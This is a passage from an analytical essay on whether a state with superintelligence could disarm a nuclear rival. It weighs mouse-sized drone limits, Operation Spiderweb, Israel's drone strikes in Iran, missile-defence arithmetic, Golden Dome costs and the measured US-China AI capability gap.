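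Insect-sized robots are much further from military use. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.29-gram machine that avoided obstacles and landed on a sunflower while a person steered it with a joystick. It carries its own sensors and processor but no battery. Its artificial muscles use 2.04 watts, about six times as much per gram as the Crazyflie's motors. If all its spare lift went to a battery, it could fly for about three minutes at most. *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system achieves sustained self-stabilizing and controllable flight* reports that another team's even lighter robot flew for more than four minutes with a battery on board. The battery and its circuit made up more than half the weight.

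| Machine | Weight | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Battery-powered flapping robot | 0.98 g | Over 4 minutes |
| Hsiao and colleagues' robot | 1.29 g | None without outside power |
| The 20-gram drone in the calculation | 20 g | 14 minutes |
| Black Hornet 3 | Under 30 g | 20–25 minutes |
| Crazyflie (brushless) | About 30 g | 9 minutes |
| Black Hornet 4 | 70 g | Over 30 minutes |

### How far better batteries could go

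A superintelligence could improve both the battery and the efficiency of flight. Physics sets a minimum power for hovering, because a rotor stays up by pushing air down:

*P* = *T*^(3/2) ÷ √(2ρ*A*)

Here *T* is the drone's weight in newtons, ρ is the density of air and *A* is the area the rotors sweep. For a 20-gram drone whose rotors sweep the area of a circle ten centimetres across, the minimum is about 0.6 watts, an eighth of what the drone in the calculation uses. Small rotors lose so much partly because air behaves like a thicker fluid at that scale. A real rotor and motor might reach half of perfect efficiency, which would cut the power to about 1.25 watts.

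The next table shows how far the drone could travel at 18 km/h on six grams of battery.

| Battery | Watt-hours per kg | Range at today's efficiency | Range at half of perfect efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lithium cell | 200 | 4 km | 17 km |
| Best lithium cells now | 500 | 11 km | 43 km |
| Theoretical limit for lithium–sulphur | 2,600 | 56 km | 225 km |
| Theoretical limit for lithium–air | 3,500 | 76 km | 300 km |

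The theoretical limits are based only on the weight of the chemicals that react. A working battery also needs a casing, electrolyte and contacts, which make up more of the weight of a tiny cell, so real batteries will stay well below those limits. No battery of these kinds would power a mouse-sized drone all the way from the coast to China's western missile silos, which are well over 1,000 kilometres inland.

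But small birds fly much farther than that. The blackpoll warbler weighs about 12 grams, roughly doubles its weight with fat in autumn, and then flies about 2,500 kilometres over the Atlantic without stopping. Fat holds about 10,000 watt-hours per kilogram because the bird takes the oxygen to burn it from the air. So physics allows a flyer that weighs as much as a mouse to cross a continent. Long range is therefore a speed assumption, though a demanding one, because nobody knows how to build an engine that small that is nearly as efficient as muscle.

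### Carriers, charging and cargo

Until somebody builds such an engine, a drone this small has to start near its target or stop to recharge. A truck, aircraft or larger drone can carry it most of the way, but the attacker then has to get the carrier past the rival's defences.

If the leader had time, the drone could recharge from sunlight instead of using a carrier. A solar panel of 25 square centimetres, about the most a mouse-sized drone could carry, would collect roughly 2.5 watt-hours on a clear day. That is enough for two 14-minute flights, which would cover less than nine kilometres in total. A journey of 1,000 kilometres would take almost four months of good weather, with the drone sitting in the open nearly all that time. *Exploiting Light To Enhance The Endurance and Navigation of Lighter-Than-Air Micro-Drones* (2026) describes a small drone that recharges from light and hangs from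 a balloon, so it needs almost no power to stay up. The balloon makes it larger, easier to see and easier for the wind to blow away.

A drone waiting on the ground uses very little power, so it could lie dormant for months with a clock and a simple sensor running. Moisture, dust and cold would gradually disable some of the drones. Before attacking, the leader would need to know how many still worked.

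To find that out, the drones have to communicate. Zango and Lan report that a radio transmitter can use hundreds of milliwatts, more power than a small drone has for all its computing, and that 20 drones sharing their maps can saturate the standard radio link. Better software and radios would help a lot with both problems. But the rival might detect any transmission, and an unexplained signal near a guarded missile base would attract attention. Short, rare messages are hard to notice, though the leader learns less from them about what the drones have found.

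A drone must also do damage when it arrives. After the battery, motors, frame and electronics, a 20-gram drone might have three grams for its payload. A few grams could harm delicate equipment in the open, but the lid of an American missile silo weighs about 100 tonnes and is built to survive a nearby nuclear explosion. A million such drones could carry three tonnes in total, but they can't easily apply it all at one point. This limit comes from the drone's size, so a superintelligence could get around it only by finding a way in that the silo's builders overlooked.

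Most of these limits weaken as a drone gets bigger. A larger drone can carry kilograms of cargo, fly into strong winds and use a better radio. If it has wings and a petrol engine, it can fly 1,000 kilometres or more, as Russia's Gerans do. Hovering time improves little with size, because the battery and the power it must supply grow together. *COMET* (2025) describes a two-rotor drone of 1.25 kilograms that hovers for 24 minutes, about as long as the Black Hornet 3. A larger drone also can't hide behind a stone or under a leaf, and radar can detect it. Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones combine the stealth of a very small drone with the range and striking power of a large one.

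### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used small drones to attack Russian bombers thousands of kilometres from the front. It launched them from trucks parked just outside the airfields, so they arrived before air defences could react, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. The drones weighed kilograms rather than grams, and each had its own human operator, according to President Zelensky, quoted in C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb devastates Russian airfields with drone strikes*.

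The Security Service of Ukraine says in *June 1, 2025* that it prepared Operation Spiderweb for more than a year and a half, used 117 drones against four Russian airfields and destroyed 41 aircraft. Outside counts are much lower. Satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed aircraft, and drone footage showed up to 23 hit, according to The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*. American officials estimated that about a dozen were destroyed, according to Air Data News' *Ukrainian drone attack on Russia reportedly destroyed a dozen planes, US says*. By the satellite count, Ukraine used about eight drones for each aircraft it destroyed, which is a very cheap way to destroy a bomber.

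The results also varied widely between airfields. Janes found five destroyed aircraft at Olenya in radar images, and Xataka On's *We Suspected the Ukrainian Drone Strike Was Destructive* reports seven at Belaya. Those two bases account for about 12 of the 15. Russia also acknowledged an attack in a fifth region, Amur, where Ukraine claims no Russian losses. Although heavy damage at two of five bases is a great success in a conventional war, it would be a failure in a disarming strike.

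The bombers were part of Russia's nuclear forces, so Ukraine showed that cheap drones can destroy nuclear delivery systems deep inside a large country. But the bombers stood in the open at known bases, visible on commercial satellite images. Russia still had its silos, mobile launchers and missile submarines, which hold most of its deployed nuclear weapons.

Russia has since moved its bombers around to protect them. In UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*, a Ukrainian air force spokesman warned in November 2026 that the bombers can fly back to European Russia within half a day and prepare another strike. Parked aircraft also remain vulnerable to other weapons. Militarnyi's *Biggest Losses Since Operation Spiderweb* (2026) reports that Russia lost at least 11 aircraft and two helicopters in October 2026, its worst month since Spiderweb, including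 two aircraft that a missile strike destroyed at their base.

### Israel's drones inside Iran

Twelve days after Spiderweb, Israel began its June 2025 war against Iran with attacks launched partly from inside Iran. Israeli agents had smuggled in parts for explosive drones, and small teams waited near air defences and missile launchers, according to FDD (2025). JNS's *How the Mossad contrived to attack Iran from within*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says the agents smuggled in parts for hundreds of drones over several years. The teams reportedly destroyed dozens of missiles before Iran could fire them.

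Israel's covert drone strikes on Iran are a closer precedent for Aschenbrenner's claim than Spiderweb, because the drones attacked missile launchers that Iran could use to retaliate. ISW's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025) judges that the covert strikes on launchers probably hampered Iran's immediate missile response. Iran still launched more than 100 drones within about six hours and ballistic missiles that evening. It fired more than 500 ballistic missiles over the 12 days of the war, which killed about 30 people in Israel with conventional warheads. A nuclear power left with even 1% as many missiles, or about five, could have destroyed several cities.

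Most of what the public knows about the operation comes from Israel, which had reasons to exaggerate. The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-Mossad chief* reports that David Barnea, then head of the Mossad, released footage of its operations to confuse Tehran.

The next table sets the two operations against the targets of a disarming strike.

| Target | What happened in June 2025 | What would still stand in the way |
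|---|---|---|
| Bombers parked in the open | Ukraine destroyed at least a dozen aircraft | Shelters, and bombers that have moved |
| Air defences at known sites | Israel reportedly disabled several | Spare radars and launchers |
| Mobile launchers near known bases | Israel hit some | Launchers that have already left |
| Dispersed launchers | Iran kept enough to go on firing | Finding them, and tunnels |
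| Missiles in silos | Nobody attacked any | Concrete and heavy lids |
| Submarines at sea | Nobody attacked any | Finding them, and the water above them |

### Leaders as targets

Leaders are much easier to attack than silos, and states have already killed leaders with drones and aircraft. During the 2026 war, Israel reportedly ran drones and commandos from Azerbaijan and from there killed the head of special operations in Iran's Revolutionary Guards (The Week, *How Mossad used Azerbaijan territory to deploy spies, elite commandos*, 2026). Azerbaijan denies this. Iran's government survived even the loss of its Supreme Leader in that war.

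A nuclear state can prepare for the loss of its leaders by naming successors, keeping some of them in bunkers and giving others authority to retaliate, much as Britain does with its letters to submarine commanders. An attacker would then have to act within minutes to kill everyone who could order retaliation or cut off their communications.

Aschenbrenner's months version relies on threats more than killing, and a threat works only if its targets know about it. A leading state that announced its drone swarm would lose the surprise it needed for a disarming strike. The rival's government could then go underground or search for the drones, and it might launch its missiles while it still could. Some officials would probably give in. The threat would be most dangerous to a state without nuclear weapons, which couldn't threaten anything comparable in return.

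### Shelters, nets, jamming and microwaves

Concrete shelters would have stopped most of the Spiderweb drones. Shelters for large bombers are expensive, but far cheaper than the bombers. Nets are cheaper still, and both armies in Ukraine hang them over roads and equipment. A net for mouse-sized drones needs a much finer mesh and can't leave any gaps, which is practical around a building but not across a country.

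Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator, or blocks satellite navigation. It works well against remotely piloted drones. Aschenbrenner's drones would steer themselves, so jamming would do little more than stop them from reporting back.

Microwave weapons attack drones' electronics and can hit many drones at once. In a 2025 demonstration, one made by the American company Epirus knocked out 49 small drones with a single pulse. A very small drone can carry little metal shielding, although a dormant drone behind a wall would be safe. The beam's intensity falls with the square of the distance, so these weapons protect a site rather than a region.

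No state can protect everything. According to *Ukraine Situation Report* (Altman, 2026), Russia told companies in August 2026 to buy their own air defences and threatened to take over important facilities that hadn't. But a nuclear force occupies far fewer sites than an oil industry does, and those sites already have fences and guards. A rival could seal and search a few hundred missile sites long before it could protect its cities. It would have to take the danger seriously in time, though, and Russia left its bombers in the open even after years of drone attacks.

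### Keeping a million drones secret

Both operations in 2025 stayed secret with at most a few hundred drones. If each drone has an independent chance *p* of being found and recognised before the attack, the probability that all *N* drones stay secret is (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Drones | Still secret if *p* is 1 in 1,000 | Still secret if *p* is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | 89% | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% |
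| 1 million | Practically zero | 37% |
| 1 billion | Practically zero | Practically zero |

To have a 90% chance of keeping a million drones secret, the leader would need *p*, the chance that any one drone is found, to be about one in 9.5 million. The successes of 2025 don't show that this is possible, because Ukraine would probably have kept its secret even if *p* had been one in 1,000. At that rate, people would find about a thousand of the million drones. Some drones would also fail in flight and fall onto roads or into gardens, where people could find them.

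The rival might not understand the first few drones it found, and better camouflage would lower *p* for every drone. But the finds wouldn't be independent, because once engineers had taken one drone apart, they would know what to look for, and searchers would find the others faster.

Aschenbrenner's argument would be stronger with fewer drones. Sending ten to each of 1,000 targets would take 10,000 drones, which would have a 90% chance of staying secret if *p* were about one in 95,000. But the leader would have to know where the targets were before sending the drones, because it would no longer have millions of drones to search with.

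## Missile defence and the arithmetic of a disarming strike

A disarming strike can still succeed if it misses a few weapons, provided the attacker can shoot down whatever the rival then launches. Aschenbrenner expects thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Pimpale thinks missile defence is what makes the scheme viable.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines the easier problem of defending the United States against one to ten North Korean missiles. It divides an intercontinental missile's flight into three phases.

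| Phase | Duration | What helps the defender | What limits the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3–5 minutes | The rocket is bright and still carries all its warheads and decoys | Interceptors must already be close |
| Midcourse, in space | 20–30 minutes | There may be time for several shots | Decoys |
| Terminal, back in the air | Under a minute | Air slows light decoys | Each battery protects only a small area |

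To hit a missile during boost, an interceptor based on land or at sea must usually launch from within about 500 kilometres of the intercept point, less than a minute after sensors detect the missile's launch. Ships can't get that close to missiles deep inside Russia or China, so the leader would need interceptors in orbit.

Space has no air to slow a light object, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The rival can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that real and false targets look alike. An AI could pick out much smaller differences in temperature or wobble than today's software can. But it would have to learn them partly from the rival's missile tests, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the rival could disguise those tests to mislead it. If good decoys leave no reliable visible difference, the defender has to disturb the objects and watch how they respond,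 since a balloon is much easier to push than a warhead. American researchers studied particle beams for this in the 1980s, but nobody has built a working system.

Air slows light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes, so terminal interceptors must be based near every city they protect. The rival can aim all its surviving missiles at a few of those cities.

The only system that now defends the continental United States against intercontinental missiles intercepts them in midcourse. It has 44 interceptors. The system hit its target in 11 of 20 tests, and none of the tests up to 2021 included complex countermeasures. Its operators would fire four or five interceptors at each object they couldn't rule out as a warhead, so they would run out after about ten objects.

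### Interceptors in orbit

A satellite in low orbit can't stay above one place, so most of a constellation is always too far away to intercept a given missile. The American Physical Society estimates how many interceptors the United States would need in orbit to keep enough within reach at all times.

| Launch from North Korea | Interceptors that fire automatically | With 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
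| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s at once | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s at once | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These are minimum figures. They assume that every interceptor works, that North Korea uses no countermeasures, and that the United States leaves Alaska and some northern cities undefended.

Defending against the Hwasong-18 takes four times as many interceptors because its engines burn for about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for the older missile. After detection and tracking, an interceptor has about 120 seconds to reach it instead of 220, so each interceptor can cover only about half the distance and a quarter of the area. A rival could make defence harder by building missiles that burn even faster.

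Doubling the speed of interceptors from 4 to 8 kilometres a second would hardly change the total weight to launch. Each interceptor would cover about four times the area, but with ordinary rocket fuel it would also weigh about four times as much.

Unlike a normal defender, a state planning a disarming strike knows when the war will start. It can order its interceptors in advance to fire at every launch from the rival's territory, so it doesn't need the 30 seconds to decide. But the rival can gain an advantage by launching all its surviving missiles together, because a constellation needs about 200 seconds to bring new interceptors into range.

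The United States has begun work on such a system, now called Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025 to defend the country against missiles from any adversary. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system broadly matching his order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with about 60% going on space interceptors. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors in orbit, enough to engage ten missiles at once. Thin air drags satellites down from such low orbits within about five years, so the country would have to build roughly 30,000 interceptors over the 20 years. Even then, Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have. Without the space interceptors, the cost would fall to $448 billion, according to Defense One.

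General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says it will cost only $185 billion over ten years, but he may be planning a smaller system than the one CBO priced. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that he wants a first stage by 2028, which would connect existing defences to guard against attacks by smaller states and surprise attacks on American leaders. A second stage, with newer technology such as directed-energy weapons, would follow by 2035.

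Companies are due to begin flight tests of space interceptors in 2027, but Guetlein has told Congress that the military won't produce boost-phase interceptors if they prove unaffordable. Congress now looks unlikely to approve the programme's next large payment. Senator Angus King has said that nationwide coverage appears to be "not in the cards" (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*).

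The official schedule therefore runs for ten years, and its first stage addresses a much smaller threat than Russia's or China's arsenal. A leader one to three years ahead would have to build far more in a fraction of the time.

### Iran's attacks on Israel

Aschenbrenner cites Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel as an example of how well missile defence can work. The defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of the incoming weapons. That figure came from an Israeli military spokesperson and included both missiles and slow drones, which are much easier to shoot down.

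In *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, Fetter and Wright (2025) consider the drones and missiles separately. Iran fired more than 200 drones and 110 to 130 ballistic missiles. Aircraft shot down essentially all the drones, and about half the missiles failed on their own. Of the 50 to 70 missiles that still threatened Israel, nine or ten hit, so the defences stopped 80–87%. The American Physical Society's estimate is lower, at 60–80%, because about ten more warheads may have landed too far from their targets to be counted.

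Iran's next two large attacks produced similar rates.

| Attack | Ballistic missiles launched | Known hits | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 110–130 | 9–10 | 80–87% |
| October 2024 | 181 | 44–45 | At most 80–86% around Tel Aviv |
| June 2025 | 574 | 49 | About 85% |

In October 2024, 32 of Iran's missiles hit Nevatim airbase. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) argues that Iran overwhelmed the defences there by concentrating its fire. Fetter and Wright suggest that Israel may have let many of the missiles through to save interceptors for populated areas, since an airbase can survive conventional warheads. A defender could not make that choice if the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

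JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025) counts 273 interceptions of Iranian ballistic missiles in June 2025 and 49 hits on populated areas, infrastructure and bases. The remaining missiles presumably failed or fell in empty places. Excluding them, the interception rate was 85%, close to the 86% that Israel's defence ministry announced, as Binnie reports in *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*.

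The June war was also a conventional version of the plan to strike first and intercept the missiles that survive. By JINSA's count, Israel reduced Iran's launchers from nearly 500 to roughly 100. Iran's later salvos were smaller and less organised, which made them much easier to intercept, but dozens of missiles still got through.

In the 2026 war, the defenders intercepted over 90% of Iranian projectiles, according to a JINSA report described in AllSides' *Over 90% of Iranian missiles intercepted, but a critical vulnerability is growing* (2026). That figure again includes drones, so it doesn't show that missile defence had improved. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes the interception rates as high but not perfect and notes extensive damage to bases.

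These successes used up interceptors quickly. Over 12 days in June 2025, the United States fired more than 150 THAAD and about 80 SM-3 interceptors, around a quarter of its stock of each, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. Libertarian Institute's *US Used Over Half of Its Advanced Missile Interceptors During Iran War* (2026) cites CSIS estimates that the country used 1,430 of 2,330 Patriots, 290 of 360 THAADs and 250 of 410 SM-3s in the first weeks of the 2026 war. The THAAD figure is doubtful because it would have left only 70, while Park, also at CSIS, later put the stock at about 250.

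Intercontinental missiles are much harder to stop than the ones Iran fired at Israel. Their warheads travel at more than 7 kilometres a second, compared with about 3 for Iran's missiles, which carried no decoys. The United States also has about 470 times Israel's area to defend. Most importantly, a defence that stops 85% of conventional missiles may save a country from serious damage, but a single nuclear warhead over a major American city could kill a million people. Fetter and Wright conclude that there is no basis for believing in an effective defence against nuclear-armed missiles. Their evidence concerns known systems, so it can't rule out one that a superintelligence might design, but Israel's record is no reason to expect one.

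### What an extra missile costs the defender

The usual objection to missile defence is that a rival can cancel it cheaply by building more missiles. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the cost-exchange ratio is ten to one against the defender. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the ratio would reverse, and the defender could afford to keep building interceptors.

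His example assumes one interceptor for each missile. By the American Physical Society's figures, a defence based in orbit would need 1,600 more interceptors for every additional Hwasong-18 in a salvo. Even at $100,000 each, those would cost $160 million, eight times the roughly $20 million the society estimates for an intercontinental missile. An interceptor and its housing weigh about 600 kilograms, so putting each one into orbit would cost another $300,000 even at $500 a kilogram, a price CBO expects only from the next generation of rockets.

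The ratio improves greatly for the leader if it strikes first. If the strike destroys 95% of the rival's missiles, the rival has to buy 20 more, for $400 million, to add one that survives. The leader then breaks even if each orbiting interceptor costs $250,000, including launch. That is close enough to Pimpale's price to make his argument plausible, but only if the first strike already works extremely well. The rival would also spend its money on the weapons most likely to survive.

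Pimpale proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. By the society's minimum figures, that would be enough to counter about 60 missiles like the Hwasong-18 launched together from one area. At CBO's average price of $22 million each, the interceptors would cost $2.2 trillion. If automation cut the price of satellites to a tenth, the constellation would cost $220 billion, plus about $44 billion a year for replacements, which a superpower could afford.

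Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, they argue that the United States would be buying an expensive defence, and that Russia and China could easily develop very effective countermeasures to it.

Ground-based interceptors don't depend on an orbit to bring them into range, so each can cost more. But decoys raise the number needed. If the defender fires four $100,000 interceptors at each object, the interceptors cost as much as a $20 million missile when it releases 50 objects that the defender can't tell apart.

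### How many warheads arrive

The first strike and the missile defence combine in a simple formula:

expected arriving warheads = *N* × (1 − *k*) × (1 − *d*)

Here *N* is the number of warheads the rival starts with, *k* is the share the attacker destroys first, and *d* is the share of the remainder it intercepts. China has about 600 warheads. If the attacker destroys 95% of them and intercepts 90% of the rest, 30 survive the strike and three get through the defences.

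The last column of the table assumes that each warhead gets through or fails independently of the others.

| Destroyed first | Intercepted | Expected to arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 95% | 90% | 3 | 5% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 94% |

For the attacker to expect fewer than 0.1 warheads to get through, the share that survives its first strike, (1 − *k*), multiplied by the share of those that its defences miss, (1 − *d*), must be less than 1 in 6,000. If it destroys 99% of the warheads first, it must intercept more than 98.3% of the rest. Even then, the chance of losing at least one city could be almost 10%.

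More interceptors would solve the problem if their shots were independent, but they aren't. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of hitting, as in the American tests, six independent shots at one warhead would give a 99% chance of at least one hit. The American Physical Society points out that extra interceptors don't help if they share a design flaw or all chase the same decoy. Suppose six warheads survive, and there is a 5% chance that a shared fault makes the entire defence fail. That fault alone adds 0.3 to the expected number of arriving warheads, three times the limit of 0.1, however many interceptors the attacker has.

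The rival can also cause such a failure deliberately. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide. The cloud would block many of the radars that track warheads, so exploding the first warhead could hide later ones.

Failures in the first strike are linked too, because warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together. Suppose the attacker is certain to destroy everything except one submarine, which carries 60 of the 600 warheads and has a 50% chance of escaping. The average share destroyed is still 95%, and with 90% interception the expected number of arriving warheads is still three. But half the time nothing survives the strike, and the other half about six warheads arrive. The chance of complete success is therefore about 50%, compared with 5% in the table, although few leaders would start a nuclear war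 with a 50% chance of nuclear retaliation.

### Launch on warning and other ways to deliver a bomb

The formula assumes that the rival doesn't launch its weapons before the attack reaches them. Many nuclear states plan instead to launch on warning, which means firing when satellites and radars detect an attack, before any warhead has landed. If the rival launches a tenth of its 600 warheads in time, and the attacker still destroys 95% of the others and intercepts 90% of everything launched, nearly nine arrive instead of three.

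A missile from Russia or China takes about half an hour to reach the United States, which leaves its leaders some time to decide how to respond. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could shorten the warning time by firing from closer. A submarine near the rival's coast could fire missiles on a low path that cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, but he estimates that the rival's leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a launch. The attacker could also hack the warning system to confuse it. He thinks a surprise attack in peacetime would be the most feasible, because most mobile launchers are then in their garrisons and only a few submarines are hidden at sea.

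This reduces the problem of finding mobile launchers, but it makes the attack depend on total surprise. The attacker would have to move its submarines into position and put enough interceptors in orbit without the rival raising its alert level. It could disguise some of the satellites, and Pimpale suggests that a constellation of orbiting nuclear weapons might pass for a data centre.

Missile defences also cannot stop a bomb that arrives some other way. Winter-Levy mentions Poseidon, the nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, and small nuclear devices that a state could smuggle into an enemy's country in advance, much as Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia. If two such devices were already in place, the attacker would expect at least two explosions even if it destroyed or intercepted every missile.

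### Why the experts disagree

Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI, because an attacker would have to solve several very hard problems at once, without a full rehearsal, while the rival keeps changing its defences. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI to have located every Chinese nuclear weapon.

Pimpale concludes that a state with a large enough lead could disarm its rivals. He lists the tasks an attacker must complete and argues that each has been too expensive so far, but none is physically impossible. Rivals could respond, but in his view the leader's AI would counter each response faster than they could produce the next one.

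Much of this disagreement is about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mostly discuss a world in which the rival has time to adapt, and Lalwani accepts that a very fast jump in AI could change the answer. Pimpale makes his claim only for a large lead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a middle position, arguing that a first strike or a missile defence probably wouldn't be enough alone, but that the two combined could plausibly work against some states. It also argues that the United States probably couldn't disarm China this way, which has its own AI industry and could keep strengthening its forces.

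They also disagree about whether money is the real obstacle. Pimpale is largely right that money limits the number of interceptors, since a rich enough state could build 100,000 of them. His argument is weaker for decoys and hidden submarines, because a cheaper sensor may still receive no usable signal.

The two sides also set different standards for success. Pimpale asks whether the strike is technically feasible, and notes that some governments might accept losing a city or two. Winter-Levy and Lalwani ask what a leader would dare to do, and for most leaders three arriving warheads would be far too many. Pimpale adds that a state with a credible ability to disarm its rival might never have to use it, because the rival could give in first. But the rival would have to believe that the strike would work, and it might still refuse if it expected even a few of its warheads to get through.

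## What rivals can do while the gap opens

A leader with superintelligence still needs time to design, test and produce a weapon that could disarm its rival. Meanwhile the rival can copy the leader's AI, strengthen its own forces or attack the project.

Suppose the lead is *L* months, the leader takes *F* months after reaching superintelligence to field its weapon, and the rival takes *C* months after reaching it to field a counter. The leader then has the weapon, and the rival has no answer to it, for

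window = *L* + *C* − *F*

months. If the result is zero or negative, the counter is ready in time.

| Lead | Leader's weapon takes | Rival's counter takes | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 24 months | 24 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 12 months | None |
| 24 months | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 60 months | 24 months | None |

The 24 and 60 months in the second column come from Pimpale's estimate of two to five years for a disarming capability. A rival can also shorten *C* by starting on some counters before it has superintelligence. If no counter exists, the window stays open until the rival builds the same weapon or stops the leader in some other way.

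### How far behind China is

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. By this measure, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, gets similar results. It put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In another assessment, it found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

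Other reports describe the race as almost level. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's finding that the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts the difference at about 3%. These figures compare scores, and a small difference in scores can take months to close. Rankings also change quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by September.

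The next table converts the lags into technology gaps, assuming the leader's weapons research runs at ten times the ordinary pace and the rival's doesn't speed up.

| Lag | Technology gap |
|---|---|
| 4 months (smallest since 2023) | 3 years |
| 7 months (average since 2023) | 5 years |
| 14 months (largest since 2023) | 10.5 years |
| 24 months | 18 years |
| 36 months | 27 years |

Only the largest lag falls within the one to three years that Aschenbrenner's main argument needs, and it is near the bottom of that range.

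The lag could grow, however. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because American export controls limit their developers' access to chips. Measurements of the lag also cover only models that outsiders can test. A company might keep its best model to itself during an intelligence explosion, which would make the true lag longer than the measured one.

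China is further behind in hacking, the ability that the months version of Aschenbrenner's claim relies on most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

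### Publication and theft

A rival can download some advanced AI for free. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3, the numbers that make up the finished model, for anyone to download, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Epoch AI reports that the best downloadable models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Any state with enough chips can therefore stay that close without spying, as long as companies keep publishing weights. But a government that saw its AI as a decisive weapon would probably stop companies from publishing them.

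The United States accuses Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", which means training their models to imitate American ones. Distillation requires access to the answers of the model being imitated, so it doesn't work on a model that a laboratory keeps secret.

Aschenbrenner expects theft, a more serious threat than distillation. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that better algorithms could soon be worth as much to the United States as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but that China could easily steal them. He thinks Chinese engineers already know how to run very large training programmes and could learn the secret ideas in an hour-long call. Spies could also steal the weights of an automated researcher. China could then start its own intelligence explosion and might overtake the United States by taking fewer precautions.

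A rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it, and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) notes that China might have too few to compete even with the same models. How much a chip shortage matters depends on what limits research. In the standard growth formula, with λ at 0.75, if the thief can run only a tenth as many copies as the leader, its research moves at 18% of the leader's pace from the same starting point. If the leader makes ten years of progress a year, the thief makes fewer than two.

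In the pessimistic version of the formula, where experiments are the bottleneck, a rival that steals the model loses much less. With a tenth of the leader's effort, its speed-up falls only from thirteenfold to about elevenfold. So the more experiments slow the leader down, the more a stolen model helps the rival keep up.

### More warheads, higher alert and AI of its own

A rival that can't catch up can try to keep its nuclear deterrent by building more warheads, but this adds little if the attacker can stop a high percentage of them regardless of how many there are. If an attacker destroys 95% of China's 600 warheads and intercepts 90% of the rest, about three would be expected to get through, and doubling the arsenal would raise that only to six. Against an attacker that destroys 99% and intercepts 99% of the rest, China would need 10,000 warheads to expect one to get through. More warheads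 help much more if the attacker has a fixed number of interceptors, because every warhead that arrives after the interceptors run out gets through.

Raising the alert level is faster. A state can drive its mobile launchers out of their garrisons and send more submarines to sea within days or weeks, without any new technology. If this cuts the share destroyed in the first strike from 95% to 80%, 12 of China's 600 warheads arrive instead of three. A higher alert level also increases the risk of accidents, especially if the state prepares to launch on warning.

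The rival could also use good AI of its own to improve its decoys and make its submarines quieter. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a deterrent, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

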